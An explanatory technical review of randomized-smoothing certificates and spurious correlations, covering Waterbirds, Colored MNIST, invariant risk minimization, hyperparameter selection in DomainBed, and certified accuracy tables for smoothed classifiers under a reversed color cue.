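# Certified robustness when spurious features change their correlation with the label

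## Spurious features, randomized smoothing and how certified robustness is measured

A classifier is certifiably robust at an input if its answer provably stays the same for every other input within a stated distance. Researchers began to look for such proofs because a change to the pixels that no person would notice can flip the answer of an otherwise accurate image classifier. A proof covers only small changes to one image. Classifiers also often fail when the images come from a different source, because many of them depend on features that went with the right answer only in the training data. For example, a classifier that has learned to spot gulls by the sea behind them will do badly on gulls at a rubbish dump, even if its answers are certifiably robust.

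### Birds and their backgrounds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, a standard dataset for studying the gull problem, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs, labeled each one "waterbird" (seabirds and waterfowl) or "landbird" (everything else), and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear in front of an ocean or a lake and 5% in front of a forest. For landbirds, the proportions are reversed.

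The task is to name the kind of bird. The bird's appearance is a *core feature* (some papers call it "causal" or "invariant"), meaning that its relation to the label stays the same in every collection of bird photographs. The background is a *spurious feature*, which predicts the label in these training images but may not do so elsewhere.

A *group* is all the examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature, so two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, so they barely affect ordinary training, which minimizes the average loss over the pooled data and is called *empirical risk minimization* (ERM). Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network this way and measured 97.3% average accuracy on test images, but 60.0% on the worst group. (The average weights each group by its share of the training set,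 whereas the test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the backgrounds.) When they stopped training after a single pass through the data, the average was still 93.8%, but accuracy on the worst group was only 6.7%. A rule that used only the background would score 95% on average and 0% on the worst group, so the briefly trained network performed much like that rule. Some of the errors may be due to wrong labels. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that three species labeled "waterbird" in Waterbirds should be labeled as landbirds.

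A *domain*, or environment, is a source of data with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels, such as one photographer's archive or one hospital's scanner. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) sorts the differences between domains into two kinds. Under *correlation shift*, the same features appear in training and test data, but a spurious feature's correlation with the label weakens or reverses. For example, half the waterbirds, or nearly all of them, now stand in a forest. Under *diversity shift*, the test data have features that the training data lacked, such as snowy backgrounds or pencil drawings of birds.

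Ye and colleagues also put numbers on both. Write p for the training distribution, q for the test distribution, y for the label and z for a value of a feature that does not determine the label. Diversity shift is half the total difference between p(z) and q(z), added up over the values of z that occur in only one of the two domains. Correlation shift runs over the values that occur in both:

D_cor = ½ Σ_z √(p(z)·q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y given z) − q(y given z)|

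If z is continuous, an integral replaces the first sum. Each measure lies between 0 and 1, and the square root gives little weight to rare features. In a simplified Waterbirds where the two labels are equally common, going from 95% matching backgrounds in training to 50% at test is a correlation shift of 0.45, and going to 5% is a shift of 0.90. Diversity shift is zero in both cases because no new backgrounds appear. If every test bird had snow behind it, diversity shift would be 1 and correlation shift would be 0.

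When Ye and colleagues estimated the two quantities on existing datasets, they found that most datasets showed mainly one kind of shift, and that most of the training methods they compared beat ERM on at most one kind. A method that handles new art styles may therefore fail when the correlation between background and label reverses. Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the correlation between color and label reverses at test time, mainly shows correlation shift.

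Correlation shift can also be described as a change in the mix of groups, as *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) does. For example, waterbirds on land can look exactly as they did in training but make up a larger share of the data.

### Proofs against small changes

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to an input x, chosen so that the classifier gets x + δ wrong. Size here means the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, a perturbation of norm 1.0 could change one pixel by all 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by about 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by about 8 levels each.

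The most successful early defenses trained networks on attacked images. Such a network often withstands the attacks its designers tried, but failing to find a harmful perturbation does not show that none exists, and stronger attacks later broke many of these defenses. A certificate rules out every harmful perturbation up to a given size, including those from unknown attacks. But methods that certified a network by analyzing it layer by layer could not handle networks large enough for realistic photographs.

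*Randomized smoothing* avoids the problem by treating the network as a black box. Start with any trained classifier f, the *base classifier*. Add Gaussian noise to the input x, meaning an independent random number for every pixel value, from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Run f on many such noisy copies. The answer that comes up most often is the answer of a new classifier g, the *smoothed classifier*. Let A be that answer, p_A the probability that f returns A on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g returns A for every x + δ with ‖δ‖ smaller than

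R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ(t) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies to the left of t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The radius grows with the noise level and with the winning answer's lead.

With only two classes, p_B equals 1 − p_A and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). People also use this short form with more classes, which is valid because p_B can never exceed 1 − p_A, but it gives a smaller radius. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.8 and p_B = 0.1, the full formula gives 0.27 and the short one 0.21. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, point out that the full formula can also certify an input on which the winning answer has less than half the votes, which the short form cannot. However, the full formula needs confidence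 bounds on several probabilities at once, and these are easy to get wrong.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains why noise gives a guarantee by describing the noisy copies of x as a round cloud centered on x. The noisy copies of x + δ form the same cloud, shifted by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the two clouds overlap heavily, so the base classifier's mix of answers cannot differ much between them, whatever the base classifier is.

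To get an exact radius, Cohen and colleagues asked for the worst case. Among all base classifiers that return A on a share p_A of the first cloud, which one returns A least often on the second? The ratio of the second cloud's density to the first's rises steadily in the direction of δ and does not vary at right angles to it. The worst classifier therefore returns A on the points where that ratio is lowest, which are all the points behind a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For a share p_A of the first cloud to lie behind the boundary, the boundary must stand at distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. The share of the moved cloud behind it is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). That is more than one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A), in other words for as long as the center of the moved cloud has not crossed the boundary. Every other base classifier with the same p_A does at least as well. (With more than two classes,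 a second flat boundary on the far side takes care of the runner-up, and the answer holds until the two shares meet.)

The same argument shows that R is the largest radius we can guarantee without knowing more about f, because the flat-boundary classifier is a counterexample for any longer δ. A real network's prediction may well stay the same much further out than R.

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but one trained without noise usually classifies noisy images poorly, which makes p_A low and the radius small or nonexistent. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained f on images with noise of the same σ. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) still lists the need for such training as a main limitation of the method.

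### From noisy copies to a radius

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling, with a procedure they call CERTIFY. Its usual settings are n₀ = 100, n = 100,000 and α = 0.001.

1. Run the base classifier on n₀ noisy copies of the input and take the most frequent answer as the guess for A.
2. Run it on n fresh noisy copies and count how often A comes up.
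3. From the count, compute a lower bound on p_A that holds with confidence 1 − α.
4. If the bound is above one half, return A with the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

Say the input is a picture of a gull over water and σ is 0.25. "Waterbird" wins among the first 100 copies and then comes up 99,000 times in 100,000. The observed share is 0.99, but the true p_A could be a little lower and the sample lucky. The Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard formula for this situation, gives 0.9890 as the lowest value that is still compatible with the count. Φ⁻¹(0.9890) is 2.29, and the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.29 = 0.57. Other counts give other radii:

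| "Waterbird" answers in 100,000 | Lower bound on p_A | Certified radius at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 50,400 | 0.4991 | none (abstains) |
| 60,000 | 0.5952 | 0.06 |
| 90,000 | 0.8970 | 0.32 |
| 99,000 | 0.9890 | 0.57 |
| 99,900 | 0.9987 | 0.75 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 |

The confidence level refers to the random sampling of noise. In at most one run in a thousand, CERTIFY returns a radius within which g's answer can change.

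The last row of the table is a ceiling. Suppose that all n copies return A. If the true probability were p, this would happen with probability pⁿ, and the lower bound is the p at which that chance has fallen to α. Solving pⁿ = α gives p = α^(1/n), so the largest radius that CERTIFY can ever return is

R_max = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

At the usual settings, α^(1/n) is 0.99993 and R_max is about 3.81σ, which is 0.457 at σ = 0.12 and 0.953 at σ = 0.25. Even a classifier that gives the same answer to every input, whose true radius is infinite, cannot be certified beyond R_max. Extra samples raise this limit only slightly. By the formula of Cohen and colleagues, a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 samples, though they give a rounded figure of roughly 100,000. Sampling is also slow. They needed 110 seconds for each image from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and certified only 500 images. *RRISE*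 (2026) gives a figure of over 1,500 GPU-hours for certifying a full set of 50,000.

### Certified accuracy and the average certified radius

A certified radius applies to a single image, so to score a classifier on a whole test set, Cohen and colleagues use *certified accuracy at radius r*, the share of test examples that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r. At r = 0 this is ordinary accuracy, with abstentions counted as errors. It never rises as r grows, and it is zero beyond R_max. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their classifier with σ = 0.25 had a certified accuracy of 77% at r = 0, 61% at 0.25, 42% at 0.5, 25% at 0.75 and 0% at 1.0, which is beyond R_max for that σ. With σ = 0.12, certified accuracy was 60% at 0.25 and 0% from 0.5 onward. More noise raises R_max but lowers accuracy. At σ = 1.00 the classifier was right on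 only 47% of the images, but its certified accuracy was still 14% at a radius of 1.5.

Many papers boil the curve down to one number, the *average certified radius* (ACR). It is the mean of the certified radii over the test set, with zero for every wrong answer:

ACR = (1/N) Σ R_i · 1[g(x_i) = y_i],

where N is the number of test examples and the bracket counts 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose that a test set has four images with radii 0.57, 0.32, 0.06 and 0.95, and that the answer to the last is wrong. The ACR is (0.57 + 0.32 + 0.06 + 0)/4, or about 0.24. Certified accuracy on the same images is 75% at r = 0, 50% at r = 0.25 and 25% at r = 0.5, and the area under that curve is again 0.24, as it always is.

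No single radius can exceed R_max, so the ACR can't either. An ACR of 0.4 is close to perfect at σ = 0.12 but mediocre at σ = 0.25, so comparing two classifiers by ACR only makes sense at the same σ and n. In *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness*, Qiao, Yin and colleagues (2024) prefer ACR to certified accuracy because the certified accuracy curves of two models can cross. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) want the field to stop using ACR.

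### An answer that will not change, and an answer that is right

The theorem of Cohen and colleagues does not involve the true label. A is the class the base classifier returns most often on noisy copies of x, so if A is wrong, the theorem guarantees the wrong answer throughout the ball. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) similarly defines a certificate as a neighborhood on which the predictions are constant. Sun and colleagues call a model *adversarially robust* around x if its answer is the same everywhere in the ball, and *robustly correct* if that answer is also the true label.

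Other papers do not keep constant predictions separate from correct ones. In *MACER*, a method that trains a network to have large radii, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020) restated the theorem with the true label in place of A and set the radius to zero wherever the classifier is wrong. This convention is sensible for a score, and ACR uses it, but it makes the "certified radius" depend on the label. Qiao and colleagues describe the robust radius in words as a range in which the prediction is correct and constant, but their formula omits the label. Delattre and colleagues write "unchanged" in their description but use the true label in their formula. These inconsistencies make little difference on test data that resemble the training data, because most predictions there are correct.

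A randomized smoothing certificate depends on the base classifier, σ and the pixels of one image. The proof does not use the image's source or how often its background occurs with its label elsewhere. CERTIFY is therefore just as valid after a shift, for example on a waterbird in a forest rather than at sea. If the base classifier relies on the background, the waterbird in the forest is labeled "landbird", and the proof that small perturbations will not change this label is sound. A large radius does not show that the label is right either. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) describes an ImageNet picture with a certified radius of 0.13. After an alteration that was larger than this radius but hard to see, a smoothed classifier mislabeled the picture with a certified radius of 0.24.

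"Robustly correct" also assumes that the true label is the same everywhere in the ball. If a small change to an image alters its true label, a model that keeps its originally correct answer is now wrong. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) studies such changes and reports experiments on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, in which models were too robust in this sense.

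Certified accuracy and ACR depend on both whether a prediction is correct and how large its certified radius is, so a shift can lower them through either. Zhai and colleagues split the error the same way, into wrong predictions and correct predictions whose radius is less than r. When the background is unfamiliar, a classifier may still predict correctly but with a smaller radius, because fewer noisy copies vote for the correct class. When a classifier depends on a spurious feature, correlation shift lowers both metrics by making more of its predictions wrong, and need not change any radius.

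In the simplified Waterbirds, a smoothed classifier could predict from the background alone and have a certified radius of at least 0.25 on every image. With 95% matching backgrounds, its certified accuracy at 0.25 is 95%. If the mix of groups changes so that only 5% match, and the images within each group stay the same, its certified accuracy falls to 5%. Half the images still show water and half still show forest, so the classifier gives the same answers in the same proportions, with the same radii and equally valid proofs.

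## Colored MNIST: a dataset whose color cue reverses at test time

Colored MNIST is a benchmark built on the same idea as the simplified Waterbirds example. It colors MNIST's handwritten digits red or green so that color predicts the label well in training but usually points to the wrong label at test time. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues introduced the dataset in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) to test a training method of the same name (IRM), which is meant to find core features. Other researchers later ran smoothed classifiers on it.

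### Construction and ceilings

The dataset has two training domains and one test domain. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), which reuses it, gives their sizes as 30,000, 30,000 and 10,000 images. The recipe for each image has four steps:

1. Give the image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip this label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, which the classifier has to predict.
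3. Copy the final label and flip the copy with probability 0.2 in the first training domain, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test domain.
4. Color the digit red if the copy is 1 and green if it is 0.

In Colored MNIST, a picture of a 7 has a preliminary label of 1, but one time in four its final label is 0, and then it is usually green in training. Color is assigned using the final label rather than the digit, so it can predict that label better than the digit does. Color matches the label (red for 1, green for 0) on 80% and 90% of the images in the two training domains and on 10% in the test domain. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) points out that an image contains exactly the digit's picture plus one bit of color. By the OoD-Bench formula, the correlation shift from the pooled training data to the test data is 0.75 if the labels are equally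 common, and the diversity shift is zero.

Shape matches the label when step 2 left the label alone. The two sets of flips are independent, so the share of images in each combination is a simple product:

| Domain | Shape and color match the label | Only shape matches | Only color matches | Neither matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First training domain | 60% | 15% | 20% | 5% |
| Second training domain | 67.5% | 7.5% | 22.5% | 2.5% |
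| Training domains pooled | 63.75% | 11.25% | 21.25% | 3.75% |
| Test domain | 7.5% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 22.5% |

A classifier that identifies every digit correctly and ignores color is right in the first two columns, which add up to 75% in every row. The color rule, which predicts 1 for red and 0 for green, is right in the first and third columns, so its accuracy is 85% on the pooled training data and 10% at test.

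No combination of shape and color exceeds 85% accuracy in training. Color is right and shape wrong on 21.25% of the pooled training images, while the reverse is true of 11.25%, so the most accurate rule always follows color. ERM therefore leads to the color rule even with unlimited data and a perfect optimizer. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) derived this in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, using a model with one bit for shape and one for color. Shape changes only the best predictor's confidence, since a red image has label 1 with probability 94% if the digit is a 7 and 65% if it is a 3.

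At test time, the same red 7 has label 1 with probability 25%. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compares seven datasets and singles out Colored MNIST for this reason. In the other six, the domain changes how the images look but probably not which label an image should get.

The 75% ceiling applies only to classifiers that ignore color. A reversed color rule, green for 1 and red for 0, would score 90% at test time. Nothing in the training data favors that rule, so a test score clearly above 75% would suggest that information about the test domain had leaked into training.

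### Invariant risk minimization

IRM tries to identify the spurious feature from differences between the training domains. It looks for a representation Φ, a function that turns an image into features, on which a single classifier w is the best possible one in every training domain. With R^e for the average loss in domain e, the objective is

minimize Σ_e R^e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, subject to: for every training domain e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower R^e than w.

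Suppose Φ keeps only the color. The best prediction for a red image is then label 1 with probability 0.8 in the first training domain and 0.9 in the second. No single classifier can make both predictions, so color violates the constraint. If Φ keeps only the shape, the best prediction for a 7 is label 1 with probability 0.75 in both domains, so the constraint holds. If color had matched the label on 85% of the images in each domain, it would also have satisfied the constraint.

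This constraint is hard to work with, because checking it means solving a separate optimization problem for each domain. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty in a practical version called IRMv1. Here Φ returns a single score for each image, positive for label 1 and negative for label 0, and w shrinks to a multiplier fixed at 1:

minimize Σ_e [ R^e(Φ) + λ · (the derivative of R^e(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ] over Φ.

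The derivative measures how the loss in domain e would change if every score grew by the same small factor. It is zero when the scores already have the best scale for that domain. Consider a color rule whose scores express 85% confidence, the best value for the pooled data. Under the usual logarithmic loss, the derivative is 0.087 in the first domain, where that confidence is too high and smaller scores would lower the loss, and −0.087 in the second, where it is too low. A shape rule with 75% confidence has a derivative of zero in both domains.

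The weight λ scales the penalty in IRMv1, which is the same as ERM when λ = 0. The squared derivatives of the color rule add up to only 0.015, while its loss, summed over the two domains, is 0.28 lower than that of the shape rule. The shape rule therefore has the lower total of loss and weighted penalty only when λ exceeds about 19.

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small networks with each method and averaged over ten runs. The last two rows are the calculated ceilings.

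| Model | Accuracy, training domains | Accuracy, test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on gray images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Color rule | 85% | 10% |
| Perfect shape rule | 75% | 75% |

The ERM network behaves much like the color rule. Its training accuracy of 87.4% is above the 85% ceiling, probably because it memorized some of its training images. Its test accuracy of 17.1% is what a classifier would score if it followed shape on about one in nine of the images where color and shape disagree. The IRM network relies mostly on shape, though color still has some influence. Its accuracy falls by about four points between training and test, compared with half a point for the network given only gray images.

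These results are experimental. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that IRM finds features that stay invariant in new domains, but only for linear models and only with enough training domains that vary sufficiently. They could not extend the proof to nonlinear models such as the networks in the table. The certified defense GLEAN still builds on IRM.

### Choosing hyperparameters without the test domain

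According to Kamath and colleagues, λ, the learning rate and the length of training were chosen for IRM in the original experiment by trying random configurations and keeping the network with the highest minimum accuracy over all three domains, including the test domain. The ERM networks had arbitrary settings. This gave IRM a considerable advantage, and nobody would have labeled test data for choosing settings in a real application.

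Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who are also two of the four authors of *Invariant Risk Minimization*, measured how much this matters. Their testbed, DomainBed, runs nine training methods under identical conditions. For each method and test domain they trained networks with 20 random configurations, chose one configuration by a fixed rule, and repeated the whole study three times. They compared three such rules. On the reversed domain of Colored MNIST the accuracies were:

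| Rule for choosing a configuration | ERM | IRM | All nine methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out images from the training domains | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0–10.5% |
| Accuracy on a training domain left out of training | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0–22.8% |
| Accuracy on images from the test domain | 30.0% | 65.2% | 28.8–65.2% |

The first and third rows come from the same training runs, so IRM produced networks that score around 65%, but they were discarded when networks were selected by training-domain accuracy. This is bound to happen because a network that uses color scores up to 85% on held-out training images, while one that uses shape scores at most 75%. Leaving out one training domain for validation hardly helps, because color matches the label on 80% or 90% of its images too.

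The main results of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz obscure this collapse because they average accuracy over all three choices of test domain. Under the first rule, the average is 52.0% for ERM and 51.8% for IRM. When the reversed domain is used for training, color matches the label on only 45% or 50% of the pooled training images, so even ERM has to use shape and scores about 73%. Averaging two such scores with the 10% on the reversed domain gives 52%.

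Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider the third rule a valid way to run a benchmark. They conclude that a method is incomplete until its designers specify how to choose its hyperparameters. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, proposed a rule that needs no test data. It favors models with high validation accuracy and low *variation*, meaning that the features of images with the same label have similar distributions in all training domains. On Colored MNIST, the share of label-1 images that are red is 80% in one training domain and 90% in the other, so color has a variation of 0.1, while shape has a variation of zero. The rule can therefore distinguish the two cues where accuracy alone favors color, but someone still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a given reduction in variation.

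Such a rule also needs training domains that differ. The same paper describes a modified Colored MNIST in which training images with label 0 always have a red background and those with label 1 always have a blue one. The background colors are swapped at test time. Nothing in the training data indicates whether the task is to classify digits or colors.

### Cases in which IRM misses the core feature

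IRM can fail because of its objective as well as bad hyperparameters. Kamath and colleagues showed this with a version of Colored MNIST that looks easier than the original. They lowered the label noise from 25% to 10% and let color match the label on 80% and 75% of the images in the two training domains, so shape, which matches on 90%, is the better cue in both. They coded the labels as +1 and −1, used half the squared error as the loss, and calculated the best predictors exactly, assuming unlimited data. In a test domain where color matches on only 10% of the images, the loss was 0.18 for IRM with its full constraint and 0.28 for ERM. It was 0.38 for IRM with the multiplier condition that IRMv1 approximates, and this simplified version relied on color more than ERM did.

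The multiplier condition is weaker than the constraint it replaces. Let u be the predictor's output when shape and color both point to label 1, and v its output when shape points to 1 and color to 0. By symmetry, the outputs for the opposite cases are −u and −v. For the squared error, the derivative with respect to the multiplier is zero in a domain when the average squared output equals the average of output times label. Both averages are linear in the color flip rate, so if they are equal in two domains, they are equal in every domain. Training domains beyond the first two therefore rule out no further predictors.

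At 10% label noise, four pairs (u, v) satisfy the condition. The pair (0, 0) ignores the image, and (0.8, 0.8) is the shape rule. The other two have u + v = 1.25 and depend on color. One of these, (0.96, 0.29), has the lowest training loss of the four, so the simplified IRM selects it.

Because v is still positive, this predictor always predicts the label that the shape indicates, as do the ERM predictor and the shape rule. All three would be right on 90% of the test images and differ only in confidence, so the failure is milder than it appears from the losses alone. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on this version, with 100 random configurations per method, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. On the original version, IRMv1 was clearly better than ERM, but choosing the network with the best training objective would have given a higher test loss than outputting zero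 for every image.

Small samples cause a different failure. The simplified IRM finds the shape rule when label noise is 25% and color mismatches the label on 10%, 20% and 30% of the images in the three training domains. Kamath and colleagues then shifted these rates by at most half a percentage point, as random sampling might. Label noise, for example, was 24.5% in one domain and 25.5% in another. No useful predictor then satisfied the condition in all three domains, and the simplified IRM returned zero for every image. IRMv1 approaches this useless solution as λ grows and ERM as λ shrinks, so a good λ must lie in between.

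Other failures occur when images from different domains have little in common. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) constructs a predictor that nearly minimizes the IRMv1 objective but does no better than ERM far from the training data. Kamath and colleagues explain that the construction needs training domains that barely overlap, so that the representation can memorize them separately. The two training domains of Colored MNIST overlap completely, since both contain red and green digits of every kind. *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues) reports that IRM can also perform much worse when the spurious correlation is very strong.

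### What label noise and two colors do to the test

The 25% label noise is meant to make color a better cue than shape. Color mismatches the label on 15% of the pooled training images, so with less than 15% label noise, the most accurate classifier would predict from shape, and ERM would no longer necessarily fail.

The noise also rules out the false solutions that Kamath and colleagues found for IRM. Solving their two equations for other noise levels shows that such solutions exist only up to about 14.6% label noise. At 25%, only the shape rule and the predictor that always returns zero satisfy the multiplier condition. These figures are for the squared error, but Kamath and colleagues found a similar failure under the logarithmic loss, with 5% label noise and the original color rates of 80% and 90%. The original Colored MNIST therefore favors IRM, because color misleads ERM as much as it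 can and the simplified objective happens to have the right solution.

Even without label noise, the problem isn't trivial, because networks tend to learn easy features first. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto et al., 2025) uses a version of Colored MNIST in which shape fully determines the label and 2.5% of the training images have a color that goes with another label. At test time, color is unrelated to the label, whereas in the original dataset the correlation reverses. In the paper's experiments, large learning rates made networks rely less on the spurious feature, both on this dataset and on several others. If ERM fails on this version, it does so because of how training proceeds, whereas in the original the color rule is the correct solution to the ERM objective. Both versions are called Colored MNIST,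 but their scores can't be compared.

Because Colored MNIST has only two labels, a classifier that gives the same answer for every image scores about 50%. An ERM network scores 17%, so a method can raise test accuracy by more than 30 points without learning anything about shape. Accuracy is convincing evidence of shape recognition only when it is well above 50%.

IRM can fail when each label has more than one color. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) describes a variant with two labels and two colors for each label. The training data was divided either into four domains, each with a fixed color per label, or into two domains, in which the two colors of each label occurred in proportions of 60:40 and 40:60. In both cases IRM did no better than ERM, while a network trained on gray images worked perfectly. This result is expected from IRM's objective if the labels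 share no colors, because every color then goes with the same label in all training domains, and color satisfies the constraint as well as shape does.

### Training on pairs that differ only in color

Some recent methods avoid having to infer the spurious feature by showing it to the network directly. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2026) recolors a training digit and trains the network to treat the red and green copies alike. Each round of training has two steps. The first step compares how much each internal feature contributes to each class score, and adjusts the network to make these contributions more similar within a pair. An extra term keeps images with different labels apart, because otherwise the network could make the contributions match by treating all images the same. The second step is ordinary training on labeled images. If the network still classifies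 the two copies differently in at least a set share of the pairs (10% worked best on Colored MNIST), the method scales the second step down to a fraction of the first.

With 1,208 pairs, about 3% of the training set, the method reached 72.8% on the reversed domain, compared with 73.1% for a network trained on gray images and 16.1% for ERM. It still reached 67.6% with 40 pairs, 71.2% with 124 and 72.1% with 388. Surner and colleagues list 66.9% for IRM, 70.4% for a later variant called meta-IRM, and 73.1% for a method that augments the training data with recolored images. They copied such figures from the original publications, so the methods were not tested under equal conditions. They also tuned their own hyperparameters on images from the test domain, though not on the ones they used for the final score. In DomainBed, this kind of selection raised IRM's accuracy from 10% to 65%.

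Bai, Currie and colleagues (2026), in *GRIT*, use pairs without retraining the whole network. They start from the features of CLIP, a large network trained on images with captions, and subtract the features of the green copy from those of the red copy for each of 256 digits. The directions in which these differences are largest should represent color. GRIT removes them from the features of every image and then fits a simple classifier to what is left. Bai and colleagues combined this with eight training objectives and averaged over ten runs. Accuracies on the reversed domain for three of the objectives were:

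| Objective | Without pairs | With a penalty on different scores within a pair | With GRIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.0% | 57.2% | 67.9% |
| IRMv1 | 59.9% | 61.3% | 70.3% |
| Fishr, which matches the variance of gradients across domains | 65.3% | 65.3% | 68.9% |

Without pairs, the eight objectives score between 17.0% and 65.3%. With GRIT, they all score between 67.6% and 70.3%. The choice of objective therefore makes little difference once the color directions are removed. Bai and colleagues chose hyperparameters on color domains held out for validation. They caution that their scores are not directly comparable to those on the original benchmark, because the features and the training procedure differ.

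Pairs give a method information that IRM does not get. Anyone who makes them already knows that color is spurious, and on Colored MNIST could turn the images gray and score 73%. Pairs are more useful when the spurious feature is harder to remove. Surner and colleagues also tested a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird appears against its usual background. With 124 pairs, each showing the same bird on land and on water, worst-group accuracy rose from 37.9% to 86.3%.

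## Smoothed classifiers tested on reversed colors

None of the networks in the experiments above came with a certificate. In a paper published at the AAAI conference in 2025, Qiao and colleagues applied randomized smoothing to Colored MNIST. They trained base classifiers with four existing methods on the two training domains, smoothed them, and certified them on the domain where color usually points to the wrong label. The best of the four was right on 27% of the test images. At radii of 0.25 and above, no certified accuracy exceeded 11%. (The paper's own defense, GLEAN, which smooths features meant to be stable across domains, scored much higher.)

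### How the four methods train the base classifier

The four methods try in different ways to make the base classifier give the same answer on nearly all noisy copies of an image.

**Gaussian training**, the method of Cohen and colleagues, applies ERM to training images with added noise of standard deviation σ. A red-and-green image of 28 × 28 pixels has 1,568 values, so noise with σ = 0.25 typically has a norm of 0.25 × √1568, or about 10, which is roughly the norm of the digit itself.

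**MACER**, by Zhai and colleagues, adds a term based on the certified radius to the training loss. Vote counts don't change smoothly with the network's weights, so MACER averages the class probabilities over several noisy copies of each image and estimates the radius from those averages. If the averaged prediction is right but the radius is below a target, the loss increases in proportion to the shortfall. Images that the network gets wrong add only the ordinary classification loss.

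*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) introduces **SmoothAdv**, which trains on attacked images. For each training image, it searches within a distance ε for the point whose noisy copies have the lowest average probability of the right label. The network then trains on noisy copies of that point with the original label. The attack has to target the smoothed classifier, because certified accuracy was noticeably lower when Salman and colleagues attacked only the base classifier during training.

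**Consistency** training rewards agreement between noisy copies. Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, minimize the average over noise δ of

CE(F(x + δ), y) + λ · CE(F(x + δ), F̂(x)),

where CE is the cross-entropy loss, F gives the network's class probabilities and F̂(x) is their mean over the noisy copies. The label y does not occur in the second term. Jeong and Shin justify this with an inequality. The share of images with a right answer but too small a radius cannot exceed the share with too small a radius, right or wrong. Pushing down the larger share takes no labels. It also means that the term enlarges the radii of wrong answers as readily as those of right ones.

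None of these objectives favors shape over color. The classification loss favors color, as it does in ERM, and if a network relies on color, MACER's penalty enlarges the radii on the 85% of training images where color predicts the label correctly.

### Results at two noise levels

Qiao and colleagues used a small fully connected network with three layers. Each training domain had 25,000 images. The test domain had 10,000, half with each label, and color matched the label on 1,000 of them. They ran CERTIFY with its usual settings. Certified accuracy in percent at σ = 0.12 was:

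| Method | r = 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.45 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 18.1 | 14.8 | 12.9 | 9.0 | 8.1 | 7.3 | 6.0 | 0.0458 |
| MACER | 23.6 | 19.4 | 15.5 | 10.1 | 7.4 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 0.0482 |
| SmoothAdv | 27.2 | 22.7 | 16.9 | 10.5 | 7.3 | 3.6 | 1.3 | 0.0518 |
| Consistency | 12.1 | 11.3 | 10.8 | 10.6 | 10.4 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 0.0488 |

At σ = 0.25 it was:

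| Method | r = 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 11.7 | 9.9 | 8.8 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 0.0744 |
| MACER | 11.2 | 10.9 | 10.6 | 9.7 | 8.5 | 5.2 | 0.0833 |
| SmoothAdv | 17.7 | 13.8 | 9.2 | 7.0 | 4.8 | 0.7 | 0.0727 |
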